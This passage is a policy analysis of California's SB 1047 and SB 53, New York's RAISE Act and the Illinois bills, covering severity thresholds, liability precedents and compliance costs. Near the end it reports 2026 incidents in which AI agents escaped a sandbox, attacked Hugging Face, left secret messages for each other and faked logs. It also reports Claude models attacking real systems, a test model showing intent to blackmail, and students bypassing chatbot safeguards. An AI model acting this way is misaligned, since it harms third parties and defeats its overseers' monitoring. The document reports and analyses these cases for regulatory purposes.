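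Courts have taken the same view of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, a much more dangerous material. In 1995 a bomb made with it killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Victims sued a manufacturer of the chemical, and in 1998 a federal appeals court ruled for the company because the bombers' deliberate crime had caused the deaths and the company could not have foreseen it. A year later another appeals court reached a similar result over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. These are probably the opponents' best precedents, because the makers of a useful product were not held liable for a stranger's crime, even though the Oklahoma City bombing caused far more than fifty casualties.

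The fertiliser cases depended largely on foreseeability, however, and negligence law doesn't always excuse a company because someone else committed the crime. If an act is careless because it gives criminals an opportunity, the crime is no defence. In 2003 a federal judge let families of September 11 victims continue a lawsuit against Boeing over its cockpit doors, because the company could have foreseen hijackers forcing their way in. The ruling came early in the case and did not find Boeing negligent.

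An AI developer whose own tests show that a model can help people make weapons would struggle to call such misuse unforeseeable, so it is in a weaker position than the fertiliser maker. Developers could reasonably complain that laws requiring them to test and publish may create evidence against them in private lawsuits, though a developer that didn't look for the danger might seem even more careless.

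In 2005, Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, with exceptions such as when a manufacturer knowingly violates gun-sales law. Opponents of the AI bills can cite this law as a precedent for protecting toolmakers. But the gun industry needed the law because makers otherwise faced some risk of liability for strangers' crimes.

Some evidence also supports Ng's prediction that motor makers would give up. In the early 1990s DuPont stopped selling certain materials to makers of permanent medical implants, after patients sued it over jaw implants that contained a little of its Teflon. DuPont won nearly all of these cases, but defending them cost much more than the sales were worth. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting most suppliers of implant parts and materials. The episode shows that the threat of lawsuits can drive away a supplier of general-purpose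 materials, even one that would win in court.

This argument works better against private lawsuits than against SB 1047, under which only the attorney general could have sued for harms to the public. Wiener made this point in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (July 1, 2024). Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes the campaigns he was answering, including an Andreessen Horowitz website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives.

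Wiener argued that the investors had left out existing tort law, under which anyone harmed by an AI model of any size can sue its developer. He wrote that his bill would let only the attorney general sue, and only if the developer of a covered model failed to evaluate it or take precautions and a catastrophe followed. He therefore considered the bill's liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than what developers already faced.

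He slightly overstated the point when he said that a catastrophe had to come first. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, an explainer by supporters of the bill, says that the attorney general could also act against developers who threatened public safety by neglecting the requirements.

Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability is limited because most people use software under a contract. Where a contract exists, courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. This would matter to a business customer that lost money, but much less to the victims of a chemical attack, who have no contract with the developer and whose losses aren't purely financial. The firm had a stronger argument that the bill gave developers new work, since tort law doesn't require audits, written safety protocols or annual reviews, though Wiener was right that the bill gave victims no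 new way to sue for damages.

Y Combinator had also asked for an approach no more burdensome than "other technologies have previously enjoyed", and Wiener answered that his bill provided exactly that. He didn't name another technology, so his letter leaves the comparison unproven. Aircraft or chemical plants would have supported his case on the size of the losses, but not on making a company responsible for what strangers do with its product.

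### Precautions against other people's crimes

A company can have a duty to make a crime harder to commit without being liable for the crime. Such duties are common for dual-use goods, which have both peaceful and destructive uses.

Dangerous pathogens come under some of the strictest rules. A US laboratory that keeps the Ebola virus or the bacteria that cause anthrax must register with the government, restrict access to people who have passed a security check, keep a security plan and report any theft or loss immediately. These rules apply even to a university developing vaccines. Congress greatly strengthened them in 2002, after someone mailed letters containing anthrax that killed five people and infected 17 others. Those 22 casualties are fewer than half of the 51 that SB 53 requires.

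Explosive precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can use to make bombs, are closer to general-purpose tools. Hydrogen peroxide, for example, disinfects wounds and bleaches hair. Since 2021 a European Union regulation has barred businesses from selling it to the public in solutions stronger than 12 percent, unless a member state issues licences for stronger ones. Sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours, regardless of how many people a bomb might kill.

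The United States has been more reluctant. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, the main ingredient of the Oklahoma City bomb. The department proposed rules in 2011 but still had not completed them more than a decade later. Opponents of AI regulation could point out that the government has been slow to place duties on sellers of a chemical already used in mass killing.

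Export controls are the closest parallel to Ng's example. Companies need a US licence to ship certain motor drives to many countries, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium need motors that run at very high, steady speeds. The rule covers drives that operate at 600 hertz or more and control the frequency precisely, whatever the buyer says they are for. So the government regulates part of a motor system as a technology, based on what it can do. The limit is high enough to leave out ordinary blender motors. Ng's argument would therefore work better against a badly chosen threshold than against the idea of having one.

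Carmakers face a similar rule. A federal safety standard requires most cars to have a lock that stops anyone from starting them without the key, partly because thieves tend to crash. Carmakers must therefore design against crimes by other people, although they don't owe damages for every crash in a stolen car. Large airliners need reinforced cockpit doors, and the FAA requires manufacturers to limit the effects of a bomb aboard any airliner with more than 60 seats, a threshold close to SB 53's casualty figure.

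These rules are a better comparison for the RAISE Act than the ones Senator Gounardes used. On the day the bill passed the Senate, he asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without seat belts or airbags (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). In TechRepublic's *New York's RAISE Act* (2025), he asked whether the state would let automakers sell a car with no brakes.

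Brakes and seat belts protect people when a driver makes a mistake or a car goes out of control. They are a good comparison for safeguards on a model that does something its developer didn't intend, and they show that the public expects safety features before a product goes on sale. The comparison doesn't help much with deliberate misuse, because a terrorist can drive a car with excellent brakes into a crowd. The ignition lock is a better example for misuse.

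Customers can use banking services for almost anything, yet US law requires banks to keep written anti-money-laundering programmes and report suspicious transactions involving $5,000 or more. Opponents can fairly reply that banks have long been a special, licensed industry.

Makers of laptops, word processors and ordinary motors have no comparable duty, even though criminals use all of these products, so the objection's third premise is correct in this respect. But having many legitimate uses doesn't by itself exempt a product or service, since pathogen laboratories, chemical sellers and banks do have comparable duties. The most plausible reason for treating a laptop differently from a virus sample is how much each adds to what a criminal could do without it.

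### The marginal-risk test

Newsom's working group recommended much the same distinction when it told policymakers to focus on marginal risk. This test explains why nobody regulates motors because they can be used in guided bombs. If one company refused to sell the bomb maker a motor, another would sell an equally good one for a few dollars. The fertiliser is harder to replace, and a live sample of a dangerous virus is much harder still. The rules broadly get stricter in the same order.

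Marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what earlier technology allowed, matters most for misuse, where a determined criminal might have caused some of the harm without the new technology. It is a less useful test for accidents. When a chlorine tank bursts, the EPA doesn't ask whether people could have been poisoned with earlier technology, because without the tank there would have been no leak.

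The Assembly committee supported its view that frontier models add expertise by describing a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students used chatbots to learn how someone without training might cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the students got around the safeguards and obtained the names of four possible pandemic pathogens, ways to make them, and DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. The exercise shows that chatbots would supply this information, but it can't show how much they added, because the committee reports no comparison with students who had only a search engine.

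In the committee's second example, researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons, including new molecules that it predicted would be deadlier than known ones. Proposing a molecule is much easier than making it, however, and SB 53 doesn't cover specialised systems like this one. The danger also appeared only after someone had changed the system, so the example clearly illustrates the chamber's complaint about modified models.

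The developers' own statements are more useful on this question. Wiener told Lofgren that OpenAI and Anthropic had identified weapons-related abilities as a potential threat from their models. TechRepublic reported that by 2025 OpenAI considered its models "on the cusp" of being able to help a novice create a known biological threat. Helping a novice do what only an expert could do before is a fairly clear example of marginal risk. Motor makers have never had to issue a warning like OpenAI's. Developers have some reason to exaggerate how powerful their products are, but such warnings also invite regulation.

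The result also depends on what the model is compared with. If rival AI models count as existing technology, every developer can say that its own model adds nothing because a criminal could use a competitor's, and no developer would have to take precautions. A shop selling strong hydrogen peroxide could likewise say that buyers can get it from another shop, which is one reason the European rule applies to every seller. SB 53 avoids much of this problem by comparing the information a model provides with information from sources other than foundation models.

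### When a model acts by itself

If the committee is also right that frontier models can do harm with little human involvement, the comparison with motors fails for a different reason. A person decides what a motor drives and when to switch it on, while an AI agent given a goal chooses many of the steps itself and may take some that nobody asked for.

The committee's examples came from tests. Some models that were losing at chess tried to hack the opposing program to make it forfeit. In another test, researchers told one of Anthropic's Claude models that an engineer who was having an affair would soon replace it, and the model showed an intent to blackmail him. The researchers designed that situation to test the model's response, so it is weak evidence about how often such things would happen in ordinary use.

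By August 2026 there was an example outside a test report. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) refers to an "OpenAI model's breach of a third-party company", in a passage about whether customers can rely on American models. The phrase attributes the breach to the model, whereas nobody would attribute a burglary to a motor. It doesn't settle who was to blame, since people still trained the model, gave it a task and decided what it could access. But if no outside criminal directed the model, Y Combinator's principle that responsibility belongs to those who abuse the tools would not identify anyone except the developer.

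The law on animals is a closer comparison in some ways, because animals also act without instructions. In California, a dog's owner is liable for a bite even if the dog has never bitten anyone before, but a breeder who sold it as a healthy puppy usually isn't. The comparison therefore supports holding an AI developer responsible only if the developer is more like the owner than the breeder.

Which comparison fits an AI developer depends mostly on control. A motor maker loses control of a motor when it leaves the factory. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for abuse, change the model or shut it down while customers are using it, which makes the developer more like an animal's owner. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can do none of this afterwards and is more like the animal's breeder. Wiener made the same distinction in his July letter, insisting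 that SB 1047's shutdown requirement applied only to models still in the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this reading of the draft, but both sides seemed to accept that control matters.

The hardest cases fall between misuse and independent action. A criminal might tell an agent to steal money and leave it to choose the victims and write the messages. The criminal is clearly responsible, but the agent has done much of the work that an accomplice would once have done. In Ng's example of a guided bomb, the guidance system is a better comparison for such an agent than the motor, because it steers the bomb after someone has chosen the target. Airliners use similar navigation equipment, and the United States controls exports of the more accurate kinds because they could guide missiles.

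## What the thresholds oblige developers to do

The objection's fourth premise is that the laws burden developers heavily. That premise was at least arguable for SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It is much weaker for SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, which mostly require companies to publish safety plans, follow them and report incidents.

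The burden of an overly broad definition depends on what developers must do about each harm it covers. If a definition wrongly includes refinery fires but developers only have to discuss them in a safety plan, they write a few extra pages. If they have to withhold a model until they can rule out such fires, they might never be able to release it.

### SB 1047's duties, in order

Under the bill that the California Legislature sent to the governor, the developer of a covered model would have had to:

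1. Before training, secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown.
2. Put senior staff in charge of following the protocol, publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general.
3. Before releasing the model or putting it to commercial use, assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards.
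4. Withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
5. Every year, review the protocol, hire an outside auditor and send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.
6. Within 72 hours, report any safety incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

The severity threshold affected most of these steps, because it defined the critical harm that developers had to test for and guard against. A lower threshold meant more to test for, though often not much more. A developer checking whether its model can help someone make a nerve agent would run much the same test whether the agent might kill 60 people or 6,000. The threshold matters more for theft, because there are far more plausible ways to steal $500 million than $50 billion.

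An over-broad definition would have hurt developers most at the fourth step, the bar on release. Many of the other duties required reasonable care, which a company can show even if its judgment turns out to be wrong. The bar on release applied whenever there was an unreasonable risk, and it did not mention care. A court would probably have judged the risk by what the developer could have known at the time, but the bill did not specify this. If the bill's catch-all for comparable harms covered refinery fires, a developer would have had to decide whether the chance of an expensive accident was reasonable across every use its customers might find for the model.

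The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in June 2024 that the requirements were "not onerous" because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power, the risk assessments resembled ones that developers already claimed to carry out, and the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control. The point about existing practice is the strongest, but a legal duty is still more burdensome than a voluntary one, because a company can drop a voluntary test when a launch is running late, while dropping a test required by the bill could have been a violation. The committee was also describing a draft that did not require outside audits until 2028, and the final bill required them from 2026.

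### Would a $500 million loss have made the developer liable?

SB 1047 used the $500 million figure to help define the harms that developers would have had to guard against. A loss above that amount would not by itself have made the developer liable, though the bill is often misread that way. The attorney general could have sued only over a violation of the act, and could have sought a penalty based on training costs only if the violation had caused either harm of any size or an imminent threat to public safety.

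Many cases would have depended on whether the developer took reasonable care. The bill directed courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how closely the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. No single factor was decisive. A developer that did well on all of them and met its other duties could have owed the state nothing under the bill, even if its model was used in a disaster.

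A loss above $500 million was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. The table compares what the attorney general could have sought under SB 1047 with what is available under SB 53. It assumes a first violation, a model that cost $100 million in computing power, and a developer large enough to have SB 53's heavier duties.

| Invented case | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model in a $600 million attack on a power grid, although the developer met all its duties | Nothing | Nothing |
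| The developer skips tests it had promised to run, and the same attack follows as a result | Up to $10 million, plus damages and legal fees | Up to $1 million |
| The developer skips the tests, and the resulting attack does $2 million of damage | Up to $10 million, plus damages and legal fees | Up to $1 million |
| The developer skips the tests, but no harm or imminent danger results | A court order to comply, but no penalty based on training costs | Up to $1 million |

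SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in the last case, because its penalty doesn't depend on harm.

Under SB 1047, a developer could have lost more than the penalty. The attorney general could also have sought monetary and punitive damages, and the bill neither capped them nor specified whose losses they covered. If they covered the victims' losses in the $600 million attack, they would have been 60 times the maximum penalty. The bill also voided any contract term that shifted this liability to customers in exchange for access to the model, so a developer could not have made a utility company accept the risk that way. These provisions support the fourth premise better than the claim about automatic liability does.

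### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics. They include how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages risks from models it runs internally. The act does not bar release, require audits or impose liability for a catastrophe itself.

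The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. The law sets no standard for how safe a developer's approach must be. The main constraint is that a company must keep the promises in its framework.

SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that helps novices make a weapon, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both release such a model without delay, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, but a vague promise isn't necessarily misleading. People who want stricter rules can therefore fairly complain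 that SB 53's duties are too weak, whereas the industry objects that the law covers too much.

A large developer's other duties are mostly about disclosure:

- With each new or substantially modified model, it publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. The report can be part of a system card, the technical document that developers often release with a model.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models.
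- It reports critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and tells an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Suppose a frontier model carries out a $2 billion cyberattack without human oversight. The developer would owe no penalty under SB 53 if it had published and followed its framework, made no misleading statements and reported the attack on time. Victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law, as they could before SB 53.

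The final RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", which California does not, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act, so New York's requirements could grow without another vote in the legislature.

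The earlier version of New York's act was much closer to SB 1047. The payments news site PYMNTS reported that this version barred developers from deployments that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act's transparency and reporting duties do not include such a bar.

### The penalties

SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, however much the model cost. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut New York's maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

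| Cost of training compute | SB 1047, first violation | SB 1047, later violation | SB 53, each violation | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation if the model cost $100 million to train, and a hundredth if it cost $1 billion. The gap will widen if training becomes more expensive. But SB 53's penalties apply per violation, so a developer that failed to send four required summaries to the Office of Emergency Services might owe up to $4 million.

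The companies that face SB 53's $1 million penalty can easily afford it. It applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is less than 0.2 percent of what such a company takes in each year. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but the act's penalty section doesn't mention them. If releasing a model a month early would earn a company $50 million, a $1 million fine for breaking its framework is unlikely to deter it, though bad publicity or a lawsuit that uses the broken framework as evidence might.

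### The cost of complying

Since the fines are small, most of the burden must come from the required work, much of which some companies were already doing. The New York State Senate bill includes a finding that the major developers had voluntarily made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, though not all of them disclosed enough. If that is right, the law adds only the work those companies would not have done anyway, including regular summaries of internal risks, a system for spotting reportable incidents, and legal review of public statements.

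If a company had to hire 20 more people at $500,000 each, it would spend an extra $10 million a year. That is less than 2 percent of revenue for any large frontier developer, and 0.05 percent for one that earns $20 billion. The number of staff is invented, and developers' own spending records since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would be much better evidence. But the extra work would have to cost several times more than this to threaten a large frontier developer.

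The worry about startups with small teams and few lawyers is mostly misplaced for SB 53. A frontier developer below the revenue line has to publish seven basic facts about a new model:

- the company's website;
- a way to contact the company;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions on its use.

One employee could probably write this in an afternoon. The company must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a safety framework. A startup that builds products on someone else's model and doesn't train a frontier model of its own has none of these duties.

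The severity threshold adds very little to the cost of compliance. If the legislature raised the casualty figure from 50 to 1,000, the same companies would still have to publish frameworks, send summaries and file reports. They would save only the effort of assessing risks between the two figures, and their tests for weapons risks would hardly change. Opponents who want to reduce compliance costs would gain more from cutting one of the reporting duties than from raising the figure.

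### What the opposition won

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 was the opponents' biggest victory, but he only partly shared their reasons. He agreed that the bill imposed stringent standards on basic functions of large systems. But he also argued that it might cover too little, because a law focused on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. Removing duties from developers of large models would have addressed his first objection, but it would have made the bill cover even less.

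Newsom later signed SB 53, which also covers large models regardless of how they are used, so he seems to have accepted such coverage once the duties were lighter. This suggests that the burden mattered more to him than the definition did. However, his veto message had also called for "severe consequences for bad actors", and SB 53's $1 million penalty cap does not fit that description very well.

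Opponents then won many changes to SB 53 itself. At an earlier stage, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a bill with an unspecified civil penalty that also let the attorney general redefine which developers were large enough to be covered. By September 2025, according to the committee, the legislature had removed that power and made a series of other concessions on the duties:

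- It dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.
- It raised the revenue line for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- It excused misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
- It let developers send their assessments of internal use to the state confidentially instead of publishing them.
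- It took contractors out of the protections for whistleblowers.
- It barred local governments from regulating frontier models themselves.

Losing the audits probably matters most for safety, because a company can more easily ignore its framework if no outsider checks whether staff follow it. The changes also removed much of the burden on developers that the fourth premise describes. The opposition seems to have cared more about audits, penalties and coverage than about the casualty figure, since it won concessions on those three while the figure stayed at its new, lower level.

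### How positions moved

SB 53's lighter duties softened some of the opposition that SB 1047 had faced. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had opposed SB 1047 outright, but their position on SB 53 was "oppose unless amended," meaning they would drop their opposition if legislators made the changes they wanted. The Chamber of Progress opposed both bills outright.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is evidence against the fourth premise, because the company has to carry out the duties itself. A large company may also support a regulation because its smaller competitors would find it harder to afford. That explanation is less convincing here, since the heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it may still hold for competition among those companies.

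OpenAI has also spoken well of these laws. In April 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company strongly supported efforts to improve transparency and reduce risk, and cited its work with lawmakers in California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties for noncompliance. The company was describing its own record after both laws had passed, so the statement is better evidence that it accepts the laws than that it wanted them.

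### Similar figures in a liability shield

In 2026 OpenAI supported Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which used a severity threshold to protect developers from liability. The bill, as Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February, set the threshold for critical harm at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages to property rights. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act used the same figures. A developer would not be liable for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had met conditions on publishing its safety practices.

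As in New York's June 2025 text, the harm had to result from a weapon or a model's autonomous crime. Quartz (2026) described developing a weapon as a critical harm in itself, but under the bill's text it would count only if the casualties or damage were large enough. The crime pathway was broader than New York's because it included crimes of ordinary negligence, while New York's required gross negligence. This brought the definition closer to accidents and helped developers, because a broader definition gave them more protection under this bill.

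The conditions for immunity were fairly easy to meet. A developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a transparency report when it released the model. It could skip these steps if it didn't reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer that complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework would also count as compliant, so meeting the requirements of California's SB 53 might have been enough for immunity in Illinois.

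Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when its highly dangerous activity causes harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with legislators on stronger liability rules, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI said it supported the bill because the bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

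The bill's threshold for immunity would also have had the odd effect of removing a developer's liability when the harm became worse. Suppose a developer's careless but not reckless safety work lets a model help someone release a poison. If the poison seriously injured 99 people, they could sue the developer for negligence. If it seriously injured 100, and the developer had met the bill's conditions, none of them could recover anything from the developer. A duty that begins at a given level of harm at least requires more of developers as the danger grows.

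According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times and sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 without a recorded vote. It had not passed as of mid-June 2026.

Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, with a casualty figure of 50. As Munis describes it, developers would have to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and the state would set up an incident reporting system. Another bill, SB 315, would require annual independent audits and the publication of redacted audit reports, restoring the duty that California dropped. The Illinois Senate Democrats announced that the bill had passed the Senate Executive Committee, and it was awaiting consideration by the full Senate in May.

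OpenAI's support for SB 3444 makes it harder for the company to argue that these figures are too low. If losses of $1 billion are ordinary accidents, the bill would have protected developers from lawsuits over ordinary accidents, and it is difficult to defend as a special rule for extreme events. Protection that began at OpenAI's own, much higher threshold for "severe harm" would have covered far fewer cases.

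This argument about consistency has limits. A company can support a bill without endorsing every number in it, and can accept immunity based on a figure it thinks is badly chosen. OpenAI did not sign the trade associations' letters against SB 1047 and SB 53, although it is a member of the Business Software Alliance, which called SB 53's definition unworkable. Still, the Illinois bills show that two leading developers were willing to support legislation with thresholds of 50 or 100 casualties, one to create duties and the other to limit liability.

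## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about the thresholds

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. By the end of July, two developers had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers without a human attacker directing them. None of the publicly known losses comes near the law's thresholds of fifty casualties or $1 billion. California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the best-known of these incidents, so the most prominent complaint about the law in its first year was that it covered too little.

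### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with the usual safety filters off, when they escaped the isolated test environment and reached the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack a real company.

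OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the break-in to July 11–13. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

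They also obtained passwords or similar credentials and some internal data. Dubach (2026) lists five customer datasets among the material they reached, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. None of these accounts mentions an injury or estimates the damage in dollars. If investigating and repairing the damage cost a hypothetical $20 million, that would be 2 percent of SB 53's damage threshold.

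Apart from the size of the loss, the attack fits SB 53's definition much better than a bus crash or a refinery fire does. The agents carried out a cyberattack that no human directed, and they evaded OpenAI's control even on the narrow reading, because they got around limits the company had set. Assuming the models were above the compute line, the severity threshold is the main reason this incident does not legally count as a catastrophe.

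### The intrusions by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

Anthropic's Kyla Guru told California legislators on August 10 that this happened because an outside company running the tests had left internet access open by mistake, although Claude was told in its instructions that it had none (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026, hearing transcript). The real organisations had names very similar to those of the invented targets.

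The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real, according to CyberScoop. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet, but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased model stopped once it decided that the target was real.

The known losses are small. According to *Anthropic says Claude reached real systems during three cybersecurity evaluation incidents*, maxrave.dev's secondary account of Anthropic's report, the model in the most serious case reached a company database holding several hundred rows of data. In another case, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran before it was removed. Guru testified that the incidents had affected no customer data.

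These intrusions could count as autonomous cyberattacks, but it is doubtful that the models evaded anyone's control. Guru stressed that Claude had not broken out of a closed environment, since the connection was already open. Opus 4.7 is the hardest case because it carried on after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic clearly did not want that, but going too far with access that was left open is different from getting around a restriction.

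Guru also said that one of the models was not a frontier model. If she meant this in the statutory sense, SB 53's definition would not have covered that model's intrusion, however much damage it did. Lowering the severity threshold would not close this gap, which comes from the compute threshold. Guru raised the possibility of lowering the compute threshold, since less capable models were also doing dangerous things.

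Even less is known about other incidents. Meta has disclosed that its models also hacked real systems during testing, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Eighty incidents would have to average $12.5 million each to total $1 billion, and SB 53's single-incident rule would normally prevent adding them together.

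### Small losses and large risks

SB 53 defines a risk rather than an actual loss, so these small losses don't show that the risk was small. Investigators can learn something about the chance of a collision from a near miss between two airliners, even though it causes no damage. A developer subject to SB 53 has to consider what its agents could foreseeably do in the future, perhaps to a hospital or a power company.

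The malicious package ran on only 15 systems, far fewer than the faulty CrowdStrike update reached. A package that programmers must choose to download would rarely spread as far as an automatic update. But the number of systems affected also depended partly on who happened to download the package and how quickly someone removed it, and neither is strong evidence of what the model could do.

The incidents also weaken the 2024 claim by the Chamber of Progress and its allies that the harms in SB 1047 were entirely theoretical. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that events had proved the critics wrong. He is right about autonomous cyberattacks, which have now happened to companies that had no part in the tests. But no such attack has yet caused a loss on the scale of the thresholds, and the 2026 incidents provide no evidence about weapons, the harm the coalition quoted from the bill.

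Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack is disputed. Bonta alleges that it was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Even if Bonta is right, OpenAI could have foreseen that agents might break into a company without foreseeing a billion-dollar loss.

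SB 53 still requires large developers' safety frameworks to cover the risk of models getting around oversight during internal use, which OpenAI's agents did. Their behavior is some evidence that this part of the law addresses a real danger, and one that is hard to describe as an ordinary accident.

### What developers have to report

SB 53's reporting duty depends on a separate term, "critical safety incident", which covers some events far below the severity threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists four kinds:

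| Critical safety incident | Must someone be hurt? | Does the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or changing or stealing them | Yes, at least one death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | Not necessarily, since property damage can count | Probably not, unless harm below the threshold counts |
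| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes, at least one death or injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Arguably |

At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that a loss of control counted only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. The rule is broader than that, because one injury is enough. The Hugging Face attack would not count under the actual rule either, because it caused no known injury.

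The deception rule is the only one that might have required a report. Mission Local reported that METR found the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking the logs looks like an attempt to deceive whoever monitors them.

The rule doesn't apply to deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and misleading the developer is a different behaviour. On that reading, the exclusion wouldn't apply, and the remaining question would be whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. Nobody has to be hurt for the rule to apply, but the severity threshold still matters because the deception must make a loss of that size more likely.

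State officials don't seem to have discussed this rule in public. The background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Assembly Select Committee on Cybersecurity and Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), mentions only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", but didn't say which one. He said this more than two weeks before METR published its findings. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to classify the incident legally until the company had finished its investigation.

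Nobody has publicly confirmed that any developer has filed a critical safety incident report under SB 53. When Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's reporting portal had received any, he gave no number and said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic. He had already described the companies' disclosures as voluntary. Critical safety incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so developers may have filed some without the public knowing.

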